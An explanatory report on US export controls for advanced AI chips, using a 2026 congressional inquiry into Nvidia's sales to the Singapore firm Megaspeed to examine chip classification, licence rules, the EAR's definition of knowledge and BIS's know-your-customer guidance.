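# Nvidia's duty to know its customers under US export law

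## The scandal and the question it raised

Nvidia is an American company that designs the processors on which most large AI systems run. Since 2022 US law has restricted sales of its most powerful chips to China. In December 2026 committees of both houses of Congress questioned Jensen Huang, the company's co-founder and chief executive, about Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation over whether it smuggled those chips into China. Megaspeed denies any wrongdoing. The case raised the question of how much the law required Nvidia to know about the companies that bought its chips and what they did with them.

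### Export controls and AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls on commercial goods. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) gives BIS this power and sets the penalties. The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), a long code that is older than the act and that BIS amends often. A supplement to the EAR contains BIS's know-your-customer guidance, a short text on what a seller should ask about a buyer and when. Much of the argument about Nvidia depends on that guidance.

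A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. The seller applies, describing the goods, the buyer, the end user (whoever will finally have the goods) and the end use (what they will do with them), and BIS approves, refuses or attaches conditions. Most American goods are exported without a licence, but advanced AI chips bound for China need one, even after they have left the United States. The EAR cover exports, such as a shipment from California to Singapore; "reexports", such as sending the same chips on from Singapore to China; and transfers within a foreign country, such as one company in Malaysia passing them to another. A server that was lawfully exported to Singapore can therefore still be unlawfully reexported. Moving goods to a user or country without the required licence is diversion, which is what most people in this story mean by smuggling.

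These chips perform enormous numbers of calculations at the same time, which suits them to training and running advanced AI models, and only a few companies in the world can make them, as ABC News explained in *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The export controls depend on this scarcity, since a country that cannot buy such chips cannot quickly make its own. BIS gave mainly military reasons when it announced the controls in October 2022, under President Biden. It said China could use advanced chips and supercomputers to develop weapons and to speed up military planning.

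The US later loosened its policy. ABC News reports that in December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licence applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Both changes came after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, so they do not excuse any diversion of the chips Megaspeed had already bought.

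### How a chip reaches its user

Nvidia designs its chips and pays other firms, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture them. Many of the finished chips go to server makers such as Dell and Super Micro, which build them into computers, often eight to a machine. The server makers sell these computers, sometimes through resellers, to companies with data centres. Megaspeed was one of these companies, an AI cloud provider that owned servers and rented out their computing power to others.

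Each handover puts another company between Nvidia and the person using the chip. The server maker deals with the cloud provider, and the cloud provider deals with the tenants, whose names Nvidia may never learn. A Chinese company can benefit in two ways. Someone can take the servers to China, or the company can rent them where they are and use them over a network. In the second case, known as remote access, the chips never cross a border, and different legal rules apply.

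Huang cited the length of this chain when House members questioned him. He said that Nvidia follows export law and requires its customers to do the same, but that there are "too many points of leakages" between the chip and the data centre, according to NPR's *Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times* (2026). This is a fair description of the trade in general, but it explains less in Megaspeed's case. Nvidia knew Megaspeed by name, sent people to its sites, and in 2025 added it to Nvidia's own block list of customers to which it will not sell.

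### From the first reports to the hearings

Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. The case became public that October, when the *New York Times* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed had helped Chinese companies get round the export controls. That year Huang maintained publicly that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", a remark the committees read back to him in 2026.

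The trade investigation became a scandal in November 2026, when news broke of Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), the former head of Megaspeed. US officials suspect that she had contact with Chinese intelligence, NPR reported. Jensen Huang testified that the possibility had never crossed his mind. For export compliance, the dates of the affair matter more than the suspected espionage. He said it lasted from late 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*, so it overlapped with the last months of Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed and with the decision to end them. Nvidia's chief executive thus had a personal tie to a customer that his own staff were supposed to be checking. He denied giving her confidential information and said that she had never lobbied him to oppose tighter export controls.

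On Sunday, November 8, Nvidia's board said it would investigate the relationship, according to Martin's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader* (2026). Nvidia announced Huang's resignation four days later. The same day, Megaspeed made its first public statement since the scandal broke, saying it took its duty to comply with US export law "extremely seriously", according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026).

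Huang was out for eleven days. On November 22 Trump called for his return, and on November 23 Nvidia announced that the board, after hearing from "senior levels of the United States government", had voted unanimously to reinstate him. The board kept its investigation open and began looking for a chief compliance officer. It had also set up a committee of independent directors to oversee export compliance. Trump said the attorney general had assured him that officials had no evidence that Huang had broken the law, and he urged Nvidia to keep examining its own compliance, as Orton reported in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (2026).

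That assurance rested on an absence of evidence, which means little if investigators had not yet questioned Huang. At the Senate hearing ten days later, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, asked him whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. "Not that I recall," he said. He also said that, to his knowledge, no law enforcement body had asked him to preserve or hand over records. CBS News reported the exchange.

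The House went first, and on December 1 leaders of the Foreign Affairs Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned Huang under oath, behind closed doors, for nearly twelve hours. That evening the Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority published a summary, *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). According to that summary, Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made on the company or on Alice Huang, or why the sales had stopped. He repeatedly said that the general counsel, Tim Teter, was responsible for export compliance and customer checks. The summary is hostile, but the transcript that followed supports its main complaint. The committees counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know".

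Teter's own closed interview, on December 2, lasted nine hours. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Affairs Committee, told reporters afterwards that Teter's testimony "absolutely" contradicted Huang's (Paoletto, *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang*, 2026). Mast also said he believed that Teter truly had not known of the affair. If so, the executive in charge of vetting customers did not know that his chief executive was involved with a woman who had run one of those customers. Nvidia said that the testimony built on Huang's and that Teter had answered questions about its compliance program.

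When Huang appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, his position on smuggling had moved well away from the denials of 2025. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told the committee's chairman, Tim Scott (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He still held that Nvidia had complied with the law, and he expressed "great confidence" that its customers were not the ones sending chips to China. When Warren said the earlier denials had misled investors and the public, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and said he had believed that Megaspeed was not diverting chips.

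In his House interview on December 1, Huang said that he had learned only after the fact that Megaspeed was on the block list, and that he did not know why. But on December 3 he told Senator Mike Rounds that the decision had followed inspections of Megaspeed's data centres, where Nvidia's people formed the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes". He may have asked his staff in between. Either way, the second answer matters more for the legal question, because it means that by June 2025 somebody at Nvidia had noticed something and acted on it.

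The committee also authorised a subpoena for the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department includes BIS, in case he failed to appear on December 17.

On December 4 the two House committees released the full 253-page transcript. The House Select Committee on the CCP's press release, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), included a joint statement in which the chairmen accused Huang of "a willful blindness to his role in our national security". The phrase resembles the EAR's definition of knowledge, which includes awareness that something is highly probable and lets officials infer that awareness from a deliberate avoidance of facts. But the chairmen were describing Huang's general attitude and did not tie the charge to any particular sale. Shortly before the release, Nvidia told the US securities regulator that its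 investigation into Huang's conduct had found "material weaknesses" in its controls over financial reporting, NPR reported. That finding concerns Nvidia's accounts and does not show that its customer checks were also weak.

### "Required to know" and "no way to know"

*Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026) put the legal question most bluntly. It appeared the same afternoon on the website of the conservative magazine *National Review*, where Jim Geraghty was senior political correspondent. His newsletter that morning had discussed Nvidia chips turning up where they did not belong, and readers had objected. By Geraghty's account, they objected that Huang and his colleagues had "no way" to know about customers who resold chips to hostile entities in China. He added Russia, North Korea and Iran to the list.

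"The law says the exact opposite," he replied. Through ECRA, he wrote, Congress authorized the Commerce Department to make regulations on knowing one's customer and on red flags, the circumstances suggesting that goods may be headed for a forbidden user, use or place. Under those regulations, he said, a company cannot sell to just anyone "and shrug" when its products end up somewhere forbidden. It must question potential customers, verify their answers, and hold back from transactions that look suspicious.

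The defenders' claim comes from a critic's paraphrase, and the prominent people who defended Huang in their own words said something else. Trump told a PBS reporter, in a conversation that Orton describes, that Huang "did absolutely nothing wrong from that standpoint", but he did not address what a chip seller can find out. The closest first-hand version is Huang's written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). He wrote that "no company alone can stop smuggling" because the problem is too complex, and that industry and government must work together to stop it. He was more careful about Nvidia's past sales, saying he believed that Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer that it believed was diverting them or would do so.

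Huang reported only what he and his company believed, which is a good deal weaker than saying they had "no way to know". That stronger claim would be hard to reconcile with his description of a global team whose daily work is to investigate potential sales and identify red flags. His own ignorance also does not settle what Nvidia knew, because a company's knowledge is spread among its staff and, by his account, Teter was responsible for the checks. The block list further weakens the stronger claim, since Nvidia's inspectors saw something that worried them and the company cut Megaspeed off. It also counts in Nvidia's favor as a sign that the checks could work, but a decision made in June 2025 reveals little about what Nvidia could have learned when it first took Megaspeed on.

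Geraghty and the people he was answering were also partly addressing different questions. His headline is about who was buying, while their objection is about what the buyers did later. A seller can know who its customer is, including the ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership), and still be deceived about where the servers go. A seller that didn't foresee a diversion may also have failed to ask the obvious questions at the start. The two claims conflict only if the answers to those questions would have given Nvidia reason to expect the diversion.

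Geraghty's case also has a gap between its headline and its text. The duties he lists are to ask, to verify and to refrain. A company could conscientiously do all three and still know nothing because a well-prepared customer lied. That company would have met a duty of diligence but not a duty of knowledge, which "had to know" implies. The word "required" also needs its own support, because the BIS text on knowing one's customer is guidance, which is not always binding.

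## Deciding whether a chip sale needs a licence

Before shipping anything, a seller must determine whether BIS requires a licence. Licence requirements are binding, although BIS's guidance on customers may not always be. The seller classifies the chip, then checks the destination country, the buyer's headquarters and ownership, the Entity List (BIS's list of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled goods) and the buyer's intended use. Nvidia can usually establish the chip's classification and destination from its own records. Ownership takes some investigation, and for three years from November 2023 a buyer's ownership alone could determine whether a sale in Singapore needed a licence.

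### Classifying the chip

The Commerce Control List, a long supplement to the EAR, gives each type of controlled goods a classification number. Powerful AI chips come under 3A090, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the thresholds. The main one is a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

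MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed, in trillions per second, at multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula doubles it because datasheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers in bits. The datasheet speed already includes the doubling, so a seller who starts from it only needs to multiply by the bit length.

Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, which is above the threshold of 4,800. With 8-bit numbers the chip is about twice as fast, but the numbers are half as long, so the score hardly changes. The higher speeds Nvidia advertises for calculations that skip zeros don't count under the EAR. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same processing speed, so it gets the same score.

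A chip can also qualify with a TPP of only 1,600 if its performance density is at least 5.92. Performance density is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, and this second test stops designers from splitting one large chip into several small ones. A weaker class, 3A090.b, covers chips somewhat below these thresholds. Nvidia designed its H20 for China to fall just outside both classes. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, and the nearest threshold is 2,400. In April 2025 the US government wrote directly to Nvidia and still required a licence for the chip.

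BIS has made one important change to the thresholds. In October 2022, it controlled a chip only if the chip had both a score of 4,800 and a fast connection to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower connections and which it could sell to China without a licence. A year later, in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS dropped the connection test and divided 3A090 into its present classes.

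Export controls still apply when the chip is built into a server. Computers that contain such chips have their own classification numbers, mainly 4A090, and others ending in ".z". BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed that the licence rule for Chinese-owned buyers covers these computers as well as loose chips. There is therefore little room to dispute how an H100 server is classified.

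### Why US law applies to a chip made in Taiwan

An H100 can go from TSMC's factory in Taiwan to a server maker elsewhere in Asia and then to Singapore without entering the United States. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) still apply under the foreign direct product rule. This rule covers goods made abroad directly with certain American technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is a product of that technology or software. It generally covers advanced chips because designers use American design software and TSMC uses American machines.

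Whether the rule applies also depends on the product and its destination. BIS wrote a version for advanced computing chips bound for China in 2022 and extended it to the whole world in January 2025. BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Singapore company that sends an H100 server on to China therefore needs an American licence, even if no American is involved in the shipment.

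BIS has set a stricter rule for chip factories, which since January 2025 have had to presume that an advanced processor belongs in the top class of 3A090 unless they have specific evidence to the contrary. A factory can rely on a datasheet from a designer that BIS recognises, or on certain confirmations that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. It cannot rely on the end user's word. BIS applied this presumption only to factories and the firms that package chips. It did not tell Nvidia to presume that a Singapore buyer was Chinese-owned until the buyer proved otherwise.

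### The destination

BIS sorts countries into groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, which for export purposes includes Hong Kong. Groups D:1 and D:4 contain countries that BIS watches for other security reasons, such as missile technology. Singapore is in none of these three groups.

BIS announced the first AI-chip controls on October 7, 2022, and published them the following week in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). They required a licence for chips sent to China. The October 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17, extended the requirement to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, but not to Singapore or Malaysia.

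In its last days the Biden administration tried to replace this list of restricted countries with a worldwide system. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence for the top class of chip wherever it went, with exceptions and easier terms for favoured countries. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but it left them in the regulations. More than a year later, *§ 742.6 Regional stability* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the regulations, still required a licence for these chips "to or within any destination worldwide", so an exporter who read only the regulations would have applied for a licence to ship to Germany.

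BIS removed that requirement on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule restored the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 and extended it to five countries with a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion": Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Sales in those five need no licence if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, has its headquarters in the United States and the seller files certain reports. The rule also created controls on renting computing power to Chinese companies.

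The Singapore requirement came seventeen months after Nvidia's last sales to Megaspeed, so it cannot make those sales unlawful. It is evidence of what BIS thought of the risk in late 2026.

### The buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent

Under the 2022 controls, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Singapore and buy advanced AI chips there without a licence, as long as the chips stayed out of China and no other restriction applied. BIS closed this gap on November 17, 2023. From that date, a seller needed a licence to supply the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the company itself was located.

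A firm can meet either half of this test without the other. A firm registered in Singapore but managed from Shenzhen may count as headquartered in China even if it has no Chinese parent. A firm run entirely from Singapore still needs a licence if its ultimate parent is a Beijing company. The test depends on where companies have their headquarters, so neither an individual owner's Chinese citizenship nor a small Chinese shareholding settles the question. If a Chinese company sells its Singapore subsidiary to a private individual, the subsidiary may immediately fall outside the rule. The chip seller then has to decide whether the change of ownership was real.

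BIS first put this requirement in section 744.23 of the EAR, among the controls on particular users and uses. The prohibitions in that section apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of the relevant fact. A seller that made proper checks and honestly but wrongly concluded that its customer had no Chinese parent did not break this rule. In January 2025 BIS moved the requirement for the top class of chips to section 742.6, where it applies regardless of what the seller knew. Nvidia sold to Megaspeed before and after that change, so the date of each shipment affects what investigators would have to show.

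The move also caused confusion because it was part of the Diffusion Rule. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements, some companies wondered whether the older requirement for Chinese-owned buyers still applied. In its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, dated May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that this requirement had applied since 2023 and remained in force. The pause covered only what the Diffusion Rule had added.

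Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) called this an 18-month enforcement gap in which Chinese firms may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, though Trump officials denied there was any gap. Eighteen months is too long on any count, since the guidance came less than seventeen months after the Diffusion Rule and only about a year after the pause was announced. BIS also has the better reading of the text, because moving an older duty to another section does not remove it. But the agency let the doubt last for a year, then told genuine data-centre operators that they could, until further notice, keep using chips they already had. This suggests that BIS did not think everyone had understood the rule.

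None of this helps Nvidia much over Megaspeed. The doubt began in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June.

Greenberg Traurig's *'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits* (2026), another law firm's guide, concludes that exporters cannot rely on a buyer's location alone and should identify its parent and headquarters before shipping. This was also good advice in 2023, because a seller could not tell whether a Singapore order needed a licence without those two facts.

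### The Entity List and its affiliates

The Entity List names companies, universities and other organisations that the US government considers a threat to its security or foreign policy. Each entry specifies which goods need a licence. For many Chinese entries, this covers everything subject to the EAR, so a seller may need a licence to send a listed university an ordinary American laptop. The requirement applies whether the listed organisation is the buyer, a middleman or the end user. Software can check every name on an order against the list in seconds, but it will not flag a new company whose name is not on the list.

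BIS tried to deal with that problem in September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations, directly or through other companies. When it suspended the rule, BIS (2025) explained that listed owners' shares were added together, so two owners with 30 and 20 percent would have been enough. BIS took the idea from a US Treasury rule that treats companies the same way if people under sanctions own half of them, according to JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China*.

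The Affiliates Rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it on November 10, 2025. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to January 10, 2027, so in December 2026 a subsidiary of a listed company is not automatically under the same restrictions as its parent. The rule never applied to Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, which had ended before BIS wrote it.

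The suspension has a limited effect on AI chip sales. A Singapore firm wholly owned by a listed Chinese company usually has a Chinese ultimate parent, so selling it an H100 requires a licence anyway. If in force, the rule would matter more for less powerful goods, and for joint ventures in which a listed company owns exactly half but is not the parent.

### Forbidden uses

Part 744 of the EAR, which contains the Entity List, also restricts what buyers may do with American goods. Some of these restrictions concern chemical and biological weapons and other military uses, but two are more likely to affect a chip seller.

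The supercomputer rule dates from October 2022 and was aimed at machines in China or on their way there. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that delivers at least 100 petaflops at double precision, or 200 at single precision, within 41,600 cubic feet (quoted in KPMG, 2022). A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second, and double precision means 64-bit numbers. By Nvidia's published figure, an H100 performs about 67 trillion double-precision calculations per second, so roughly 1,500 of them reach 100 petaflops. They would fill fewer than 190 eight-chip servers, a small installation by the standards of AI companies.

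The supercomputer rule adds little for the H100, because shipping one to China already requires a licence. It matters more for ordinary processors and networking equipment that could otherwise go to China without a licence, because they may need one if the seller knows they are for a supercomputer there.

The military rules similarly require a licence for a range of less sensitive goods, including some ordinary electronics and computers, if the seller knows that a military user in China will receive them or that the buyer will put them to military use. A separate rule for military intelligence covers everything subject to the EAR. A seller cannot check any of this from a datasheet or a shipping address, so it has to ask what the machine is for and consider whether the answer makes sense for that customer.

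### One server, three buyers

Suppose a server maker in Taiwan offers a machine with eight H100s to three customers. The first is a Singapore firm with Singaporean owners. The second has an office in the same building but a parent company in Shanghai. The third is a university in China that is on the Entity List. Nothing suggests a forbidden use, and both Singapore firms intend to keep the server in Singapore. The table shows whether each sale needs a licence.

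| Buyer | October 2022 to November 2023 | November 2023 to November 2026 | Since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore-owned firm in Singapore | No | No, in practice | Yes |
| Singapore firm with a Chinese parent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Listed university in China | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"In practice" allows for the Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide requirement was in the code from January 2025 but which BIS never enforced.

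The university is the easy case. The seller can recognise it by name, and the sale needs a licence both because the server is going to China and because the university is on the list. The sale would still need a licence if BIS took the university off the list, because of the destination. Before BIS loosened its policy in January 2026, it would normally have refused an application to send such a server to China.

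The middle column contains the hard case. For three years, the two Singapore firms could order the same machine for the same address and the same promised use, but just one of the sales needed a licence. The only difference was a company in Shanghai, which did not have to be named on the order.

Since November 2026, local firms and subsidiaries of Chinese companies in Singapore have both needed a licence, but American-owned firms there can buy without one. Japan is not among the newly restricted countries, so local firms there can still buy without a licence, while subsidiaries of Chinese companies still need one.

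Geraghty's headline is close to right on this point. Nvidia, or whoever made the sale, had to find out who owned a Singapore buyer to know whether the sale was lawful without a licence. But for much of the period the rule forbade only sales made with knowledge of a Chinese parent company, so whether a mistaken sale was legal depended on what the seller knew and whether it had avoided finding out.

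## What a seller must know and ask about its buyer

### What counts as knowledge

A seller can have "knowledge" of a fact under the EAR without being certain of it. BIS's binding definition, in part 772 of the regulations (*Definitions of Terms*), includes both "positive knowledge" that a circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Officials can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts. The definition also applies to the phrases "reason to know" and "reason to believe", which in other branches of law can cover mere carelessness.

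Suppose a sales manager ships servers to a customer in Singapore, who sends them on to Shenzhen. If the customer had written beforehand that the servers were going to Shenzhen, the manager had positive knowledge. If the customer had only asked how to connect them to the power supply of a building in Shenzhen, and the manager filed the message and shipped anyway, BIS could infer knowledge from conscious disregard. BIS could also infer knowledge if the manager had avoided the facts by telling the customer never to mention destinations in writing. But if nothing pointed to Shenzhen and the manager never wondered where the servers would end up, the manager did not have knowledge, even if a more curious person would have found out.

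BIS's *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004) proposed judging sellers by the standard of a reasonable person and replacing "high probability" with "more likely than not". It also proposed a safe harbor to protect sellers who followed set steps. None of this was in the definition in force in August 2026, so a seller can still lack knowledge because it was careless, and taking care doesn't guarantee it protection. The EAR put no number on "high", but it presumably means well above even odds, since BIS proposed "more likely than not" as a change.

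The blog NYU Compliance & Enforcement calls awareness of a high probability "an equal alternative to actual knowledge". In practice, investigators can make their case without a document in which someone at the company admits to knowing.

It is less clear when a company, as opposed to one of its employees, knows something. After BIS charged Amplifier Research with "acting with knowledge" of illegal exports, Export Law Blog pointed out that neither the definition of knowledge nor the section on violations settles whether a company knows whatever each of its employees knows. BIS says, though only in guidance, that an employee's knowledge can count as the firm's. On that view, what a salesperson or site inspector had learned about Megaspeed could count as Nvidia's knowledge, even if Huang himself did not know it.

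BIS has also treated an outside warning as knowledge. In a case about cameras, it concluded that the exporter Unisol knew its sale was illegal because another company had notified it. The law firm GW Thompson Law questioned whether a tip-off could prove knowledge when the recipient might never have read it. The doubt is reasonable, since large companies receive many warnings and some are wrong. But a company that knows of BIS's approach would be unwise not to read them.

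### The prohibitions that depend on knowledge

Part 736 of the EAR, BIS's *General Prohibitions*, allows a company to sell without a licence unless the regulations require one. It also sets out ten prohibitions, two of which matter most when a customer turns out to have been dishonest.

General Prohibition Five forbids a seller to "knowingly" supply goods without a licence to an end user or end use that part 744 prohibits. Until January 2025, this ban covered unlicensed sales of the most powerful chips to Chinese-owned buyers. Awareness of a high probability that a Singapore firm had a Chinese parent was enough to count as knowledge.

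The Entity List is also in part 744, but Nvidia would not have found Megaspeed on it at the time of its sales. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six affiliates in November 2026, on the day Nvidia reinstated Huang (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*).

General Prohibition Ten bars anyone from selling, financing, storing, transporting or servicing goods with knowledge that a violation "has occurred, is about to occur, or is intended to occur" in connection with them. In 2024, for example, selling servers to a Singapore-owned firm in Singapore needed no licence, but the sale broke the prohibition if the seller knew that the firm meant to send them to China without a required licence. The prohibition also applies after delivery. A seller that learned a year later that its servers were unlawfully in Shenzhen could not repair them, although its original sale would still have been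 lawful if it had not known of the plan.

This is the binding rule that comes closest to addressing Geraghty's complaint about companies that sell "and shrug". But it only restricts what a company does once it has knowledge, and does not require the company to seek that knowledge.

Other prohibitions apply regardless of what the seller knew. General Prohibition Three covers foreign-made goods under the foreign direct product rule, including chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. It has no knowledge condition when the licence requirement comes from part 742, as the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of these chips has since January 2025. A seller that made an honest mistake about a buyer's parent would then still be in violation, and the mistake would affect only the penalty.

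### BIS's six steps

BIS's know-your-customer guidance explains how a seller should behave under the rules that depend on knowledge. It first appeared in 1996, 22 years before ECRA, the statute from which Geraghty derived it. BIS prints the guidance within the regulations, as Supplement No. 3 to part 732, which makes it look like a rule, but BIS writes in the introduction, "This guidance does not change or interpret the EAR."

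The guidance has six steps. Suppose a four-month-old Singapore company orders 500 H100 servers worth more than $100 million and offers to pay cash.

1. **Look for red flags.** BIS's list includes a customer with little or no business background, and one willing to pay cash for a very expensive item when the terms of sale call for financing. This order has both. Other items on the list are reluctance to discuss the end use, refusal of routine installation, vague delivery dates, and a freight company as the final destination. BIS warns that the list is incomplete.

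2. **If there are any, inquire.** The seller should ask who will use the servers, for what, and in which country they will end up. BIS calls this a duty.

3. **Do not "self-blind".** The seller must not cut off information that would normally reach it, for instance by telling its sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going. A policy of avoiding bad news does not protect a company from liability, and BIS usually treats it as a reason for a heavier penalty.

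4. **Make sure that staff pass warnings up.** Senior people responsible for compliance should be able to judge what the sales staff have heard. BIS may regard a failure to arrange this as another form of self-blinding.

5. **Reassess.** The buyer may turn out to be a new subsidiary of a Singapore telephone company, with a suitable data centre and plenty of its parent's money. That explains both red flags, and the sale can go ahead. If the directors won't reveal who is paying and the seller ships anyway, it risks a finding that it had knowledge.

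6. **If doubts remain, refrain or go to BIS.** The seller can drop the sale, or give BIS all the relevant information, normally in a licence application, and wait for a decision.

Although the second step uses the word "duty", ignoring a red flag is not a separate offence under the EAR. If a seller ignores the cash offer and the customer keeps its servers in Singapore and has no Chinese parent, nobody has broken the 2024 rules. If the customer instead sends the servers to Shenzhen, BIS can use the ignored warning as evidence that the seller knew they would go there. The guidance matters because sellers can learn from it in advance what BIS will treat as evidence of knowledge.

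### When a seller may take the customer's word

Under the second step, a firm can also rely on the information it receives if that information contains no red flags. It then has "no affirmative duty" to inquire, to verify, or to "go behind" what the customer has said, unless the EAR expressly impose one.

Geraghty's article linked to this guidance, which includes both duties he described, questioning buyers and verifying their answers. But he omitted that these duties begin only once there is a red flag. With that condition, his argument is that a company must investigate red flags before it sells. This is a sound reading of BIS's position but a weaker claim than his headline, because a seller that sees no red flags may accept a buyer's own account of who it is.

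The passage would still protect Nvidia less than it first appears to. BIS refers to red flags in information that "comes to your firm", which includes what sales staff, engineers and site inspectors learn, as well as what reaches the compliance department. The passage also covers only rules that depend on what the seller knows, so since January 2025 any seller of the most powerful chips that has taken a buyer's word about its parent company has done so at its own risk.

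There is also an exception where the rules expressly require a seller to do more. In September 2025, BIS added an affirmative duty to the guidance through its Affiliates Rule. Under that rule, which is now suspended, a seller that knew a foreign party to a sale had an owner on the Entity List would have to work out the size of the stake or, failing that, obtain a licence where that owner's listing required one. Cleary Trade Watch highlighted the rule's phrase "affirmative responsibility". BIS's January 2026 terms for selling H200s to China (Federal Register, 2026) include "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures that the company receiving the chips must follow.

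The express requirement that matters most to Geraghty's argument is newer still. In the summary of its November 2026 rule on remote access, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that chip exporters must "perform robust due diligence on their customers". This includes checking for any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Geraghty published two weeks after the rule took effect, and his statement that companies "are required to perform due diligence" was nearly right about the law in December 2026.

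But his headline was in the past tense, and Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed long before BIS imposed this requirement. BIS also described the checks as part of complying with the new control on data centres that serve Chinese companies. As Morrison Foerster explains, that control applies when the seller has "knowledge" at the time of the transaction that the chips will go to such a data centre, so even BIS's strongest language on due diligence concerns a rule that depends on what the seller knew.

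### The May 2025 guidance on AI chips

The 1996 steps apply to all controlled goods, including lasers and aircraft parts. On May 13, 2025, weeks before Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, BIS added advice specific to AI chips. Its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists eleven new red flags and seven checks.

Several of the red flags suggest that a buyer may be a front. The buyer may have almost no presence online, or its English and foreign-language websites may differ in suspicious ways. Its address may be a home, a law office or a virtual office, or one it shares with an organisation on a US restricted list. The goods may be going to a freight forwarder or another business that has no use for large numbers of AI chips. The buyer's address may also be in a country for which the chips need a licence.

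It is also a red flag if the seller doesn't know where the chips will be installed, or cannot determine whether the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. The same is true if a data centre cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and floor space for the servers, or if an AI cloud provider cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

Two of the flags are so broad that they are hard to use. One covers customers that had never received advanced AI chips before October 2022, and the other covers customers that had received some by then and have received significantly more since. The first large controls date from that month, so a surge in orders afterwards might well come from a smuggler. But ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and demand for AI chips rose worldwide, so almost every serious customer since then has been either new to the market or buying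 much more than before.

BIS advised companies to check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it, and whether its line of business fits the order. It said they should also tell customers for which countries a licence is needed, and obtain a signed statement of the end user and end use. The data centre should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the equipment. BIS called site visits or independent audits a "best practice" for confirming these assurances.

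BIS singled out data centres with at least 10 megawatts of capacity as deserving additional scrutiny. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts, according to Nvidia, so 10 megawatts would run roughly 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, before allowing for cooling. A Chinese company could train a large model by renting that many chips.

BIS also suggested questions for the customer to answer in its signed statement. They cover whether the customer will use the chips itself, keep them in stock, resell them or rent out their computing power, to whom it will resell any chips, and where the customer, the end user and their ultimate parents have their headquarters. The customer would also promise to follow the EAR and to pass the same obligations on to its own customers. BIS added that an unwillingness to answer may itself be a red flag.

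None of these checks is binding. BIS wrote that companies "should" make the seven checks, called its questions "suggestions", and told companies that have their own certifications to consider whether to add the suggestions to them. The document does restate General Prohibition Ten, which is binding. BIS also warns sellers that they may not deliberately avoid learning about a sale to escape a licence requirement.

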